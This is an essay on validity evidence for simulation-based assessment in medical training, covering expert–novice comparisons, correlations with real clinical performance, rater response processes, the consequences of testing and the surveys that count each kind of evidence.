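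Expert–novice comparisons are confounded, which means that several explanations fit the same result. Cook argued against these comparisons in a 2015 article. Cook and Hatala quote its conclusion that they are "most interesting if they fail to discriminate groups that should be different", or if they find differences where there should be none. A test of surgical skill has a serious problem if surgeons do no better on it than students, but we learn very little if they do better, because nearly everyone expected that result.

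Finding that experts outscore novices supports a test less than finding no difference counts against it. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose experts outscore novices on 95% of tests that measure the right skill and on 80% of tests that measure something else, because many other things also increase with seniority. An educator who starts by giving a test a 50% chance of measuring the right skill should raise that to 54% if experts score higher and lower it to 20% if there is no difference.

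Even when scores are valid, a study may find no difference because it was too small or because the groups did not differ in the relevant experience. Boulet and colleagues expected trainees who had spent more weeks on hospital rotations in acute care to score higher, and for critical care they did. For anaesthesia the correlation was −0.05. The researchers explained that everyone in the study had already spent at least four weeks in anaesthesia, so their experience varied little. That is plausible, but they only offered this explanation after seeing the result. If researchers explain away every missing difference, they can never conclude that the scores are invalid, which is the one strong conclusion this kind of comparison can support.

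### How two groups can produce a correlation of 0.5

If a sample mixes experts and novices, the difference between the groups can by itself produce a correlation between simulator scores and performance with real patients. The correlation may therefore not be much better evidence than the group difference, even though it appears to be.

A hypothetical study measures equal numbers of novices and experts on the simulator and with real patients. On both measures, the novices average 0 and the experts average 2, with a standard deviation of 1 within each group. Within each group, the two measures are unrelated.

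The average for the whole sample is 1, so each group's average is one unit away from it. That adds a variance of 1 (one unit squared) to the variance of 1 within the groups, for a total of 2 on each measure. The covariance, which measures how far the two scores move together, is 0 within each group. Between the groups it is 1, because the novices are one unit below average on both measures, (−1) × (−1) = 1, and the experts are one unit above on both, 1 × 1 = 1. The correlation is the covariance divided by the product of the two standard deviations:

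1 / (√2 × √2) = 0.5

In this example, simulator scores have a correlation of 0.5 with real practice, which would please many researchers, but the scores don't help rank people within a group. If they are normally distributed, a randomly chosen expert will outscore a randomly chosen novice about 92% of the time. But if a hospital chooses between two novices by simulator score, it has a 50% chance of picking the one who is better with patients. Any other characteristic with the same gap between the groups, such as a suitably scaled measure of grey hair, would have the same correlation with real practice.

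The correlation also depends on whom the researchers recruit. If the groups are *d* standard deviations apart on both measures, and the measures are unrelated within each group, the pooled correlation is *d*² / (*d*² + 4). A gap of one standard deviation gives 0.2, and a gap of three gives 0.69. Researchers could therefore raise the correlation by recruiting more senior experts, without changing the test.

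Pooling experts and novices also makes the test look more reliable. Suppose simulator scores have a variance of 1 within each group, half signal and half noise, so the reliability is 0.5. If the difference between the group means adds 1 to the signal variance and nothing to the noise, the reliability rises to 1.5 / 2 = 0.75.

In practice, a simulator score probably has some relation to real performance within a group. The example assumes none to show that the pooled correlation can be 0.5 even when the score is unrelated to performance within either group. Researchers can check by calculating the correlation separately for novices and experts, although they will need more people in each group to estimate it well.

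### When group comparisons are worth making

Comparing experts with novices is still worthwhile because it is a cheap way to find out early that a test doesn't work. When two groups are two standard deviations apart, a study with about six people in each has an 80% chance of detecting the difference. For a gap of half a standard deviation, it would need about 64 in each. If surgeons and students get similar scores on a simulator, the team can fix or drop it before spending money on harder studies.

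*Validating the virtual* compared experts with novices to sort the individual measurements made by an ultrasound simulator. It accepted a measurement as having validity evidence if the two groups differed significantly on it. This test is a sensible way to discard measurements but a weaker reason to keep them, because about one in 20 measurements with no relation to expertise would pass by chance, and measurements that reflected some other advantage of seniority could also pass.

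*Learning to diagnose collaboratively* relied largely on an expert–novice comparison as validity evidence for a simulation that teaches medical students to share information with colleagues. The paper accepts the grey-hair criticism and does not claim that the comparison proves the simulation measures the intended skill. Relying on this comparison seems reasonable for a teaching tool, but it would not be enough for an exam that decides who may practise.

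For an exam of that kind, comparing people at neighbouring stages of training is more useful. They have more in common, so a difference between them has fewer other explanations, and the comparison is closer to the decision the examiner has to make. In *Assessment of surgical skills on a novel expert-informed immersive virtual reality simulator*, every novice scored below the pass mark and every experienced surgeon scored above it, but the comparison included nobody with intermediate experience.

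The lumbar puncture study also included intermediate doctors, who did as well as the experienced ones on the first attempt. On the second, they scored about halfway between the novices and the experienced doctors, and neither gap was statistically significant. The experienced doctors clearly beat the novices both times. Dagnone and colleagues also found that senior residents outscored junior ones, but family doctors doing an extra year of emergency medicine could not be distinguished from either group. The family doctors were a small and varied group, which may explain the result better than a flaw in the test. Still, an examiner could not assume from these results that either test would distinguish intermediate doctors from those above or below them.

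Comparing the same people before and after specific training rules out still more alternative explanations, because their seniority and general experience barely change during a two-day course. Cook and Hatala cite higher scores after training as part of the evidence for their lumbar puncture checklist. But people may also improve because they have taken the test before, so researchers need a second group that repeats the test without the training. And if the training uses the same simulator as the test, trainees may only be getting better at using the simulator.

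Comparing people who happen to have taken a course with people who haven't gives weaker evidence. In Boulet and colleagues' study, the 16 trainees with a current certificate in advanced cardiac life support averaged 63%, compared with 57% for the other 21. The researchers pointed out that the course covers two of the ten scenarios, an abnormally fast heart rhythm and a heart block. They added that people who get the certificate are often interested in fields such as emergency medicine and might have done better anyway. A more specific prediction would help separate these explanations. If the course made the difference, certificate holders should be well ahead on the two heart-rhythm scenarios and roughly level with the others on, say, an asthma attack. If they are ahead on everything, their general interest or ability is the more likely reason.

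## Evidence on response processes, patient outcomes and consequences

Few studies of medical simulation have examined how raters and examinees arrive at a test's scores, whether the scores predict work with real patients, or whether anyone is better off when a hospital acts on them. Agreement between raters and higher scores for experts do not settle these questions. The existing studies illustrate what such evidence can add and why it is hard to collect.

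### How raters and examinees arrive at scores

One simple way to study the response process is to find out why raters disagreed about particular items, as van der Heide and colleagues did with their newborn resuscitation videos. In the passage that Cook and colleagues quote, raters had trouble with an item on whether the trainee had checked how the baby responded to extra fluid, because the check came at the end of the scenario and was hard to see on the videotape. Some raters left three other items blank, probably because they couldn't see the performance well enough to score it. The items on giving oxygen and on deciding whether to insert a breathing tube had unclear criteria.

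A second camera would help with the first item but not with the last two, which need clearer criteria. Kappa is low for all three items, so a team that looked only at kappa might retrain its raters to spot something the camera had not recorded.

Researchers can also measure whether rater training works, as Rosenstock and colleagues did in *Residents lack knowledge and practical skills in handling the difficult airway* (2004). Thirty-six Danish anaesthesia residents each treated a simulated patient whom they could neither ventilate nor intubate, and three observers independently scored the videos. Part of the scoring covered crisis resource management, which is how a doctor leads, communicates and uses help in an emergency. Only the two observers trained to rate these skills agreed with each other to any extent.

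We would expect this if training works, but there was only one untrained observer, who may have been an unusual judge. A stronger study would randomly assign about a dozen raters to training or no training and compare the groups. Even the trained observers' scores correlated only modestly, at 0.43. By the standard formula for adding raters, the average of their two scores would have a reliability of about 0.60.

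The observers agreed better on the objective parts of the scoring scheme, with kappas of 0.63 to 0.78. Rosenstock and colleagues concluded that assessors should be trained and should use only well-defined objective measures. Using only such measures could exclude leadership and communication, which are hard to define objectively. Observers would then agree better, but the test would leave out skills that help keep patients safe.

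Starting from disagreements also can't reveal a mistake that all the raters share. If every rater gave high marks for instrument handling to trainees who seemed confident, agreement would be excellent, but the item would measure confidence. Think-aloud studies could reveal such a mistake, because raters say what they are thinking as they score and researchers compare those reasons with the skill that each item is meant to measure. Cook and colleagues found no study that had asked raters to think aloud.

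The review also seems to contain no evidence on examinees' thinking. Its definition of response process evidence includes such thinking, but all six forms on its final list concern raters, recordings, data security or the way scores were combined. So researchers in the 217 studies don't appear to have checked, for instance, whether trainees who gave the right drug had worked out what was wrong with the patient or had recognised the scenario from a practice session. This may be partly because such data are awkward to collect. A trainee who has to explain every decision during a simulated cardiac arrest will perform differently. Researchers can replay the video afterwards and ask trainees for their reasons, but trainees may give tidier reasons than they had at the time.

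Test security counts as response process evidence for a similar reason. A trainee who has heard about the scenario from a colleague is remembering an answer, so the score no longer reflects clinical judgement. An examiner who uses the same scenario all week can check whether scores rise from Monday to Friday. A rise would suggest a leak, but it could also mean that the raters became more lenient.

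### Simulator scores and work with real patients

To find out whether a simulator predicts clinical performance, researchers need two scores for each person, one from the simulator and one from real care.

Weersink, Hall and colleagues (2019), in *Simulation versus real-world performance*, compared emergency medicine residents' scores in simulated resuscitations with their scores in the emergency department. In both settings, assessors judged how far they could trust each resident, using a rating scale adapted from an existing simulation exam. Using the same scale makes the scores easy to compare, but any flaw in it affects both sets of scores, which can make them agree more than they should.

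An Australian trial, *Simulation-based clinical assessment identifies threshold competence to practise physiotherapy in Australia*, also used one form for both simulation and real patients. Total scores in the two settings had a correlation of 0.51, with similar correlations in the three areas of practice (0.47 to 0.60). The pass/fail result is more useful because examiners have to decide who passes. Candidates who passed in simulation had nearly eight times the odds of passing with real patients, though the 95% confidence interval was wide (2.6 to 24). The location of the assessment also predicted who passed in real life, possibly because examiners or conditions varied between locations. If so, the real-life exam was an imperfect standard too.

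A meta-analysis of research up to February 2013 combined 33 studies that had compared simulator scores with measures taken in the workplace. The studies had 1,203 participants in total, an average of 36 each, and most of the studies involved doctors in specialist training. The reviewers pooled the correlations separately for what clinicians did with patients, how long they took, and what happened to the patients.

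The last column of the table expresses each correlation in terms of a choice a hospital might face between two trainees, assuming both measures are normally distributed.

| Measure in the workplace | Studies | Pooled correlation (95% confidence interval) | Chance that the trainee with the better simulator score also does better at work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinician's behaviour | 27 | 0.51 (0.38 to 0.62) | 67% |
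| Time taken | 7 | 0.44 (0.15 to 0.66) | 65% |
| Patient outcome | 5 | 0.24 (−0.02 to 0.47) | 58% |

Simulator scores do better than a coin toss, which would give 50%, so they give a hospital some information about how trainees behave with patients. The estimate for patient outcomes comes from five studies, and its confidence interval includes zero.

The reviewers concluded that simulators with well-established validity evidence could replace workplace assessments for some procedural skills. That seems fair for the three tools that had large pooled correlations of their own, but an average over many tools is a poor guide to any particular one. Of the 33 studies, only two reported evidence on response process and only one on consequences. Any studies that mixed beginners with experienced clinicians will have inflated correlations.

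Kundhal and Grantcharov (2009), in *Psychomotor performance measured in a virtual environment correlates with technical skills in the operating room*, avoided that last problem by studying surgical residents with similarly limited experience, but they studied only ten. In a sample of ten, a correlation must reach about 0.63 to be statistically significant. If the true correlation were 0.5, a study of this size would miss it about two times in three, and any significant correlation it found would be too high. If researchers and journals are more likely to publish significant results, pooling many small studies will overestimate the correlation.

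Exam records can provide much larger samples, because examining bodies can look up how thousands of people are practising years later. The Educational Commission for Foreign Medical Graduates, which certifies doctors trained abroad before they enter US residencies, required them to take a standardised test of clinical and communication skills. *Do clinical and communication skills scores on credentialing exams predict potentially inappropriate antibiotic prescribing?* compared scores on this test with prescriptions for colds and sinus infections, which antibiotics seldom help. Doctors with higher interpersonal scores prescribed fewer antibiotics, even 8 to 15 years into practice. Scores for taking a history, examining patients, diagnosis and management were not significantly associated with prescribing.

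The researchers suggest that residency improves clinical skills so much that earlier clinical scores soon become outdated, while communication skills may be more stable. Alternatively, declining to prescribe an antibiotic may depend mostly on explaining the decision to a disappointed patient, in which case the clinical scores might still predict other outcomes, such as missed diagnoses. When a study uses a single workplace measure, a test's apparent validity can therefore depend on which skills that measure reflects.

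### Why patients' results are a poor measure of one clinician's skill

Simulator scores predict clinicians' behaviour twice as well as they predict what happens to patients. Chance could explain much of this difference, because serious complications are rare and one clinician's record contains very few of them.

Suppose half the residents in a hospital cause a complication in 2.5% of the central lines they place, and the other half in 5%. Each resident places 20 lines a year. By the end of the year, about 60% of the safer residents will have had no complications, but so will 36% of the riskier ones.

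Now suppose that a simulator test sorts these residents perfectly into the safer and the riskier. The true complication rates are each 1.25 percentage points from the average, so their standard deviation is 1.25. The observed rates vary much more, because with 20 lines a single complication adds five points to a resident's rate. Their standard deviation is about 4.4 points. The correlation between the test and the observed rates is the ratio of the two:

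1.25 / 4.4 = 0.28

Even a perfect test would thus have a correlation only slightly above the pooled figure of 0.24. If each resident placed 200 lines, its correlation would be 0.68. A weak correlation with patient outcomes therefore gives little reason to reject a simulator and no reason to trust it.

Comparing groups of residents helps, but it still requires many patients. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference between 2.5% and 5%, a hospital would need about 900 lines from each group. It would need even more because lines placed by the same resident are not independent. Researchers often overlook this. Reviewers judged that only 14 of 50 studies measuring the effect of simulation training on patients had used the right unit of analysis.

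A patient's result depends on more than the clinician's skill and chance. More than two-thirds of the studies reviewed in *The role of simulation in the development of technical competence during surgical training* used time taken as a measure of skill. In a real operation, however, time also depends on the severity of the disease and the patient's anatomy, and a fast surgeon isn't always a safe one. Supervisors step in when a weak resident is struggling, which protects the patient but hides the weakness. If a department gives its hardest cases to its best clinicians, they may even have worse results than their less skilled colleagues.

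Many simulation studies do not measure patient outcomes. *The Role of High-Fidelity Team-Based Simulation in Acute Care Settings* found only four studies that tried to, although all the researchers ultimately wanted to help patients. Most of the other researchers said that patient outcomes were beyond the scope of their study or would need far more statistical power. The review *Evaluating the impact of simulation on patient outcomes in pediatric and neonatal critical care* included only 16 of the more than 2,400 studies it screened. Most of these compared one hospital before and after a training programme, so the results could reflect changes that were already under way.

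Both reviews were about training rather than assessment. If patients do better after their doctors take a course, the course probably works, but the doctors' test scores may still be meaningless. Clinicians' rated behaviour with patients is usually a more practical standard for checking scores than patients' health. It is less important, but it is much closer to the skill being tested, and researchers can observe it every time.

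### What happens when people use a test

*Consequences Validity Evidence* (Cook and Lineberry, 2016) treats a test as an intervention, with benefits, costs and side effects like those of a medical treatment. A drop in complications is a consequence of the test if it happens because the hospital introduced the test, whereas a finding that residents with high scores later have fewer complications shows a relation between the scores and another variable.

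The most direct way to measure consequences is to give the test to a random half of the trainees and later compare the two halves. Medical researchers have run trials like this for diagnostic tests, including a bowel examination that screens for cancer. Where a hospital can't randomise, it can compare trainees with an earlier year group, although any difference then has more possible explanations.

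Most of Cook and Lineberry's published examples come from research on observing trainees with patients. Scheidt and colleagues (1986) filmed medical students in two outpatient consultations each. Students whose teacher reviewed the first film with them did better in the second consultation than students who reviewed it alone or had no feedback, so the assessment helped only when a teacher took part.

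In a study by Kroboth and colleagues (1996), faculty watched interns examine a patient, scored them on a 56-item form and discussed the case with them in detail. At the end of the same session, the interns recalled 46% of the teaching points that the evaluators believed they had made, and only 27% of the points on the original form. The interns therefore missed most of the intended educational benefit, even though the form may have recorded their skills accurately.

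A review of 55 studies of such observation tools found consequences evidence in 11, all of it about actual effects. Simulation research has little consequences evidence, and most of it concerns pass marks. Cook and Lineberry now prefer to call a pass mark "preconsequences" evidence, because it influences the consequences but isn't one of them. They consider even a carefully set pass mark fairly weak evidence until someone has examined its effects in practice.

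Eight critical care experts from five institutions set the passing standard for the central-line checklist in *Procedural competence in internal medicine residents*. Cook and colleagues cite it as a well-documented pass mark, but no resident whom faculty rated competent reached it. Either the standard was too high or the faculty were too lenient, and we can't tell which from how the standard was set.

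Comparing actual with expected pass rates is an easy way to notice a problem like this. One of the few simulation studies to do so examined a skills test for combat medics. The comparison is informative only if researchers have a reason for the rate they expect and state it beforehand. If a fifth of trainees are unsafe, a failure rate of 10% could be far too low, even if it satisfies the people who run the course.

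Cook and Lineberry describe a hypothetical trial that would produce much better evidence. Ten institutions randomly assign residents to one of two pass marks on a lumbar puncture simulator, the existing mark or one 12% higher. The researchers then count how many lumbar punctures the residents do on patients and how many complications follow. They need both counts, because a stricter standard could reduce complications merely by keeping residents away from patients.

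Stefanidis and colleagues' study of movement measurements looked at an actual effect, but its definition of success was weak. The researchers decided in advance to consider the measurements valuable if they prolonged training. Almost any additional requirement, even a pointless one, will prolong training for someone. The only other simulation study of an expected effect was about adding simulation to Israel's national anaesthesiology exams.

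None of the 217 simulation studies reported unexpected effects, but there may have been some. A test can fail competent people and send them for training they don't need. Teachers may drill students on the test and teach little else, in which case scores on that test could rise while scores on others stay flat. Staff who are busy examining one year group may neglect another. Researchers can anticipate and measure many of these harms. To find the rest, Cook and Lineberry recommend interviews and other qualitative methods, because a questionnaire covers only the effects its designers thought of.

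Consequences evidence can show that a testing programme has failed without showing why. Cook and Lineberry give the example of a test meant to find students who need help with listening to the heart. If those students get extra teaching but are no better a year later, the items may have been flawed, or too many competent students may have fallen below the pass mark. The test may also have measured knowledge when the problem was skill, or the extra teaching may have been useless. Only the other sources of evidence can distinguish between these explanations.

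Timing is also a problem, since nobody can observe the effects of using a test until people have used it for a while. Cook and Lineberry therefore suggest starting with evidence that takes fewer resources to collect, then studying consequences if the results are good. This is sensible as long as researchers do take the second step.

### The dispute over whether consequences belong to validity

Measurement theorists disagree about whether a test's effects bear on its validity. Messick and Kane hold that they do. Cook and Lineberry quote Messick as calling the evaluation of these effects "a key aspect of the validation of test use", and Kane as calling the effects "the bottom line in evaluating decision procedures".

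Several critics want a narrower definition of validity. W. James Popham, an American testing specialist, agrees that people should study the effects of tests, but thinks validity should refer only to the accuracy of the conclusions people draw from scores. Gregory Cizek separates what a score means from whether a particular use of the test is justified, and wants evidence for each. Denny Borsboom and his co-authors have the narrowest definition. For them, a test is valid if the attribute it is meant to measure exists and differences in that attribute cause differences in scores, regardless of how people use the scores.

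Suppose a line-placement test identifies unsafe residents perfectly, and the hospital sends them for extra practice that does not help them. Both sides would tell the hospital to change what it is doing, but the critics would call the test valid and the programme a failure, while Messick and Kane would deny that the evidence supports this use of the scores.

The two sides are closer than their definitions suggest. Kane says that a decision procedure may fail even when it rests on perfectly accurate information, which is the distinction the critics want to draw. Messick counted a harmful effect against a test's validity only when it resulted from a flaw in what the test measured. For example, the scores are at fault if short trainees fail more often because the examiner has set the bed too high, but may be accurate if one hospital's trainees fail more often because they have had less teaching.

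Shepard (2016) defends the broader definition by arguing that people always design a test for some purpose, so they should validate it for that purpose. She blames part of the confusion on Messick, who presented his theory in a table that separated evidence from consequences and interpretation from use, which encouraged people to treat these as separable. She answers the complaint that the broad definition makes validation an endless task by arguing that researchers can use Kane's approach to decide which claims to check first.

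Lane (2014), in *Validity evidence based on testing consequences*, proposes starting from a theory of action, an account of how a test is supposed to produce its benefits. For the line-placement test, the theory might be that residents who fail will practise more, that practice will improve their technique, and that better technique will prevent infections. Researchers can check each step, which lets the hospital find out where the plan fails. The critics could accept this approach if it were called something other than validity evidence.

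The remaining dispute is mostly about who must investigate a test's consequences. The Center for Assessment's *Face It* treats consequences as being as important as a test's content or the thinking it calls for. If they are part of validity, a developer who claims that a test is valid for a purpose must investigate them; otherwise, the developer can stop at accuracy and leave the effects to the hospital, which may never study them. Critics reply, fairly, that a test shouldn't become less valid because someone has misused it. The broader view can allow for this. Cook and Lineberry quote an earlier article by Shepard in which she holds that users who adopt a test for a purpose its developers never studied become responsible for validating it.

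Before a hospital used the line-placement test to decide who may work alone, Messick and Kane would want evidence for every step from the performance to the effects of the decision. Some of that evidence can't exist until the test is used, so the hospital would have to begin with a supervised trial. Popham and Cizek would ask for much the same evidence but treat the evidence about effects as separate from validity. Borsboom would want an explanation of how skill at placing lines produces the scores, which makes response process evidence central. Under a narrower definition of validity, researchers would therefore not have to study consequences to establish validity, but Borsboom's definition would make the shortage of response process evidence more serious.

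## Why the imbalance arose and whether it has lasted

Cook and colleagues gave two reasons why some kinds of validity evidence were much more common than others in medical simulation. Researchers often collected whatever evidence was convenient, and many had a narrow view of what counts as evidence. Small samples from single hospitals probably contributed too. These explanations account well for the many expert–novice comparisons, but less well for the shortage of evidence on response process and consequences.

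### Convenience

A teaching hospital has students, residents and specialists in the same building, so researchers can compare novices with experts in a few afternoons. Of the 217 studies that Cook and colleagues coded, 148 included residents, 92 included practising doctors and 55 included medical students. To compare simulator scores with real care, researchers would have to put an observer on the ward and wait for each trainee to get a suitable patient.

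In general, fewer studies had the kinds of evidence that were harder to collect. Ninety-eight studies compared simulator scores with a separate measure taken within a month, but only seven used one taken later. Studies also reported agreement between raters about three times as often as agreement between stations. A second rater can score an existing video, whereas a second station takes more of every trainee's time.

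Researchers without experts at hand tend to report a different kind of validity evidence. *Outcomes, Measurement Instruments, and Their Validity Evidence in Randomized Controlled Trials* (Tudor Car, Kyaw and colleagues, 2022) reviewed 126 trials of virtual and augmented reality in the teaching of medical students. Of the 64 trials that used virtual-reality simulators, 35 reported validity evidence for their outcome measures, each in only one form, usually internal consistency or another kind of reliability. The review used a different coding scheme from Cook's, so the percentages aren't comparable, but the result fits the idea that researchers report whatever evidence their design already provides.

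Some evidence on response process takes almost no effort to collect, so convenience doesn't explain why this kind of evidence was so rare. The 117 studies that reported agreement between raters already had the data to find out which items the raters disagreed about, and could then have investigated why, but at most five did. Comparing the actual pass rate with the expected one is also easy, yet only three studies did it.

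Researchers can sometimes get data on patients, too. Ong, Tan and colleagues (2021), in their review *Applications of Extended Reality in Ophthalmology*, describe a study of 17,831 cataract operations by trainee eye surgeons. The capsule that holds the lens tore in 4.2% of operations by trainees without access to a simulator and 2.6% of those by trainees with access. Researchers could use records like these to check whether low simulator scores predict complications. But of the ten non-randomised studies of cataract surgery on patients in the review, only one, with 30 residents, related simulator scores to later surgical performance. The other nine tested whether simulator training had worked.

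### Small samples

The median study in Cook's sample had 32 trainees, and half of the studies had between 20 and 60. With 32 people, a study has an 80% chance of detecting a correlation of about 0.48. That is just enough to detect a link between simulation scores and clinicians' behaviour if the true correlation is 0.51, the pooled estimate from earlier research. For patient outcomes, where the pooled estimate was 0.24, a study would need about 134 clinicians for the same chance. A study comparing surgeons with students can detect a difference with a dozen people.

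Small samples also rule out some analyses of internal structure. Only two of the 217 studies used factor analysis, which needs far more participants than most of the studies had. Studies at a single hospital can't show whether a pass mark has different effects elsewhere.

The choice of analysis may also keep samples small, since a team that plans only to compare experts with novices has no reason to recruit more people. Sample size can't explain why nobody asked raters to think aloud, because ten raters would be plenty for a useful think-aloud study.

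### Frameworks that leave out two sources

The classical view of validity has no category for response process or consequences, the two sources that researchers seldom studied. Most studies in Cook's sample used this view or a narrower one, 24% used no framework, only 3% used the five sources, and none used Kane's approach.

This explanation fits the pattern better than convenience does, because it accounts for the lack of even the response process evidence that is easy to collect. But the evidence for it is only a correlation, and researchers who already want to compare experts with novices may choose a framework that requires nothing more.

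Using Messick's five sources doesn't guarantee better validity evidence. *Development and validation of a simulation-based assessment tool in colonoscopy* (2023) has an entry for each source. Its entry for response process is that a single expert instructed all the participants and supervised every assessment. This probably made the test fairer, but Cook's rules would give it no credit because it is a procedure. The evidence on consequences concerned a pass mark. *Validating the virtual* also followed Messick's framework, and its evidence on relations with other variables came largely from comparing eight experts with 21 novices.

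*Development and evaluation of a technology-enhanced simulation to measure physician decision making* (2026) went further. The researchers built a simulation of trauma triage, in which doctors decide where injured patients should be treated. They analysed what the doctors did during it, which is response process evidence, and compared the results with the same doctors' decisions in practice. They put off studying consequences because they wanted to understand the test's other properties first.

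If every team does the same and then moves on to another simulator, nobody will study consequences. *The ABCs of DKA*, which describes a simulator for treating a dangerous complication of diabetes, notes that a single study usually can't collect all five kinds of evidence. Its researchers concentrated on four and left out response process.

Incentives may also matter. People who have built a simulator have little reason to study the response process, because these studies often reveal faults such as unclear items or poor camera angles. *Simulation-Based Training Tools for Cleft Lip Repair* warns that developers who evaluate their own simulators may judge them too favourably. Researchers also have an excuse for leaving out consequences, since measurement theorists still disagree about whether consequences are part of validity. *The Validation of Surgical Simulators* (2022), a guide to the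 terminology, calls this source of evidence "somewhat controversial" but acknowledges that it is important.

### What later reviews found

The field grew quickly around the time of Cook's review. *Gathering Validity Evidence for Surgical Simulation* (Borgersen, Naur and colleagues, 2018) reviewed studies published between January 2008 and July 2017. The number of studies rose from about 30 a year in 2008–2010 to 70–90 a year in 2014–2016. Only 6.6% of the 498 studies reviewed used Messick's framework. Most used outdated ideas such as face validity, which is whether a test looks appropriate to the people who take or use it.

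That is about twice the share in Cook's sample, but still very low. Nor had individual studies become larger. The 498 studies had 18,312 participants, an average of 37 each, while the surgical studies in Cook's sample averaged roughly 50. (Cook's team had left out the weaker studies, which may have been smaller.)

Researchers still use the older vocabulary. *Feasibility, usability, and validity assessment of a novel plug-and-play virtual endoscopy simulator* (2025) tested construct validity by checking whether experienced endoscopists outperformed other people. For criterion validity, it compared the time people took on the simulator with their years of experience and the number of endoscopies they had done. Both tests check whether more experienced people do better. *Quality over quantity* (2026) calls a robotic surgery simulator a "validated platform" and says that correlations with earlier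 operating experience support its predictive validity. Such correlations show that scores reflect surgeons' past experience, but not whether the scores predict how well surgeons will operate in future.

*Reviewing the current state of virtual reality integration in medical education* (2024), which examined 69 earlier reviews, offers an encouraging sign. Fourteen of the reviews mentioned whether a simulator could distinguish novices from experts, and 13 mentioned whether simulator performance correlated with real performance. These counts don't show that the two kinds of study are equally common, since a review that mentions one kind may have found only a single study of it.

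Two later reviews counted how many publications had evidence from each of the five sources:

| Review | Subject | Last search | Publications | Content | Response process | Internal structure | Relations with other variables | Consequences |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cook and colleagues | All technology-enhanced simulation | May 2011 | 217 | 63% | 6% | 76% | 94% | 9% |
| Ong and colleagues | Eye surgery simulators | April 2020 | 20 | 90% | 45% | 25% | 95% | 10% |
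| *Simulation-Based Training Tools for Cleft Lip Repair* | Cleft lip simulators | August 2026 | 24 | 54% | 79% | 17% | 21% | 0% |

The most consistent result is the shortage of consequences evidence. The cleft lip review found none in 24 publications, but even that could be chance. If 9% of such publications had this evidence, a sample of 24 would contain none about one time in ten. The eye surgery review also included studies from before 2011, so it doesn't cleanly compare earlier and later research.

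Much of the large apparent rise in response process evidence probably comes from looser counting rules. Of the 19 cleft lip publications credited with such evidence, 14 had only limited evidence, most often that the researchers had partly standardised how they gave or scored the test. Most of the 19 would probably have received no credit under Cook's rules.

*Evaluation of objective tools and artificial intelligence in robotic surgery technical skills* (Boal, Anastasiou and colleagues, 2023) used even looser rules for response process evidence. It reviewed 247 studies published up to February 2022, and its examples of such evidence included rater training, random assignment of participants and enough participants for adequate statistical power. Random assignment and adequate power are good features of a study, but they don't show how raters or examinees arrive at a score. Under these rules,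 57 of the 58 studies of the most widely evaluated rating scale had response process evidence.

Boal and colleagues also treated automated scores as free of rater bias and inherently consistent. A computer measures the path of an instrument in the same way every time, but a short path may not make an operation safe. Automation also does not make different measurements agree with one another. The review reports internal consistency ranging from unacceptable to good for one of the simulators it describes as inherently consistent.

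The lower figures for internal structure don't necessarily mean that researchers had become less careful. Cook's 76% came from the stronger half of the literature, and only 39% of all 417 studies reported any reliability data. The cleft lip simulators were mostly built for training, and 14 of the 24 publications collected only participants' opinions, such as how realistic the model was or how confident they felt afterwards. Researchers who don't score performances can't check whether raters agree or compare experts' scores with novices'.

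Some parts of the field have no published counts of validity evidence by source. In *Colonoscopy competence assessment tools*, Khan and colleagues (2021) judged each direct-observation tool as a whole. Three of the 13 tools had strong validity evidence, according to the author commentary on the review. *Determining current approaches to the evaluation of the quality of healthcare simulation-based education* (2023) reports that critics have questioned the rigour of studies linking nursing simulation to better patient outcomes.

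### Tests that many researchers have studied

Counts of single studies may be too pessimistic, because evidence for a test can build up over many studies. The Fundamentals of Laparoscopic Surgery examination is a good case to check. Surgeons use a training box to move pegs, cut a pattern, tie off tissue with a loop and sew with two kinds of knot. The American Board of Surgery made the examination a condition of certification in general surgery, so the scores affect nearly every general surgery resident in the United States.

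A systematic review up to February 2013 found 23 studies of the examination's validity, with 1,280 participants in total. Every source had some evidence, but the distribution was very uneven:

| Source of evidence | Studies (of 23) | What the studies contributed |
|---|---|---|
| Relations with other variables | 22 | Mostly differences between training levels |
| Internal structure | 3 | Reliability of at least 0.77 |
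| Consequences | 3 | Pass marks |
| Content | 2 | How surgeons chose the tasks, and a revision of the scoring |
| Response process | 2 | Rater training, with checks of raters' accuracy and retraining if needed |

Fifteen of the 23 studies had evidence from a single source. None investigated whether the examination helped or harmed trainees or patients, although it was already part of certification.

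Years of research had nevertheless produced some valuable evidence. Scores correlated at 0.77 to 0.81 with ratings of surgeons during real gallbladder operations. Researchers also made good use of comparisons between training levels. In an earlier version of the test, scores on two tasks, applying clips and placing mesh, were not significantly related to training level, and both tasks were dropped. Several studies found the same problem in a third task, tying off tissue with a loop, but it was kept even though it was the most expensive. The reviewers suggested dropping it unless new evidence supported it.

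Content evidence was unusually weak for such an important test. Five expert surgeons had agreed on the original tasks, but the published account didn't explain how they reached agreement. So high scores show that a surgeon can do these tasks, but leave some doubt about whether the tasks cover what a new surgeon most needs.

The Objective Structured Assessment of Technical Skills (OSATS), which examiners use to rate surgical trainees at a series of stations, has similar gaps. Another systematic review, which covered work up to February 2013, applied Kane's four inferences to 29 articles. The evidence generally supported using OSATS to give trainees feedback. For high-stakes decisions, the review found little evidence for generalisation beyond agreement between raters, and none linking scores from a full set of stations to performance in real clinical settings. No study had examined the effects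 of decisions based on the scores.

Later research has filled part of this gap. One study followed surgical residents who had taken an OSATS examination in their first year. In their second year, those who had passed received better evaluations than those who had failed, under all three methods the researchers used to set the pass mark. By the fourth year, only one of the methods still separated the two groups. This is evidence that the examination predicts later performance, and that some pass marks predict it for longer than others. The study doesn't show whether failing led to training that helped anyone.

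In robotic surgery, the most widely studied rating scale is the Global Evaluative Assessment of Robotic Skills. Of the 58 studies in Boal and colleagues' review, 22 took place at least partly in operating theatres, so this scale has been tested outside the laboratory. The studies compared its scores with other rating scales, counts of errors and computer measurements. Yet the only evidence about the consequences of testing was a cut-off that the reviewers call arbitrary and benchmarks based on experts' scores. For OSATS, the review covered 23 studies in robotic surgery and reported no evidence about consequences. Boal and colleagues concluded that tools for assessing robotic skills need further evaluation before anyone uses them for accreditation.

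So evidence accumulates for popular tests, particularly on how scores relate to performance in real operations, but much more slowly on what happens when people act on the scores.

### Testing outside simulation

The same shortage appears in educational and psychological testing more broadly. In *Sources of Validity Evidence for Educational and Psychological Tests*, Cizek, Koons and Rosenberg (2007) surveyed tests in the *Mental Measurements Yearbook*, which publishes expert reviews of tests. They recorded which view of validity each review reflected and which kinds of evidence it described. Few reviews reflected the modern view, and evidence on consequences was almost entirely missing. In a 2010 follow-up, Cizek and other colleagues looked for such evidence in journals and at conferences, and again found next to none.

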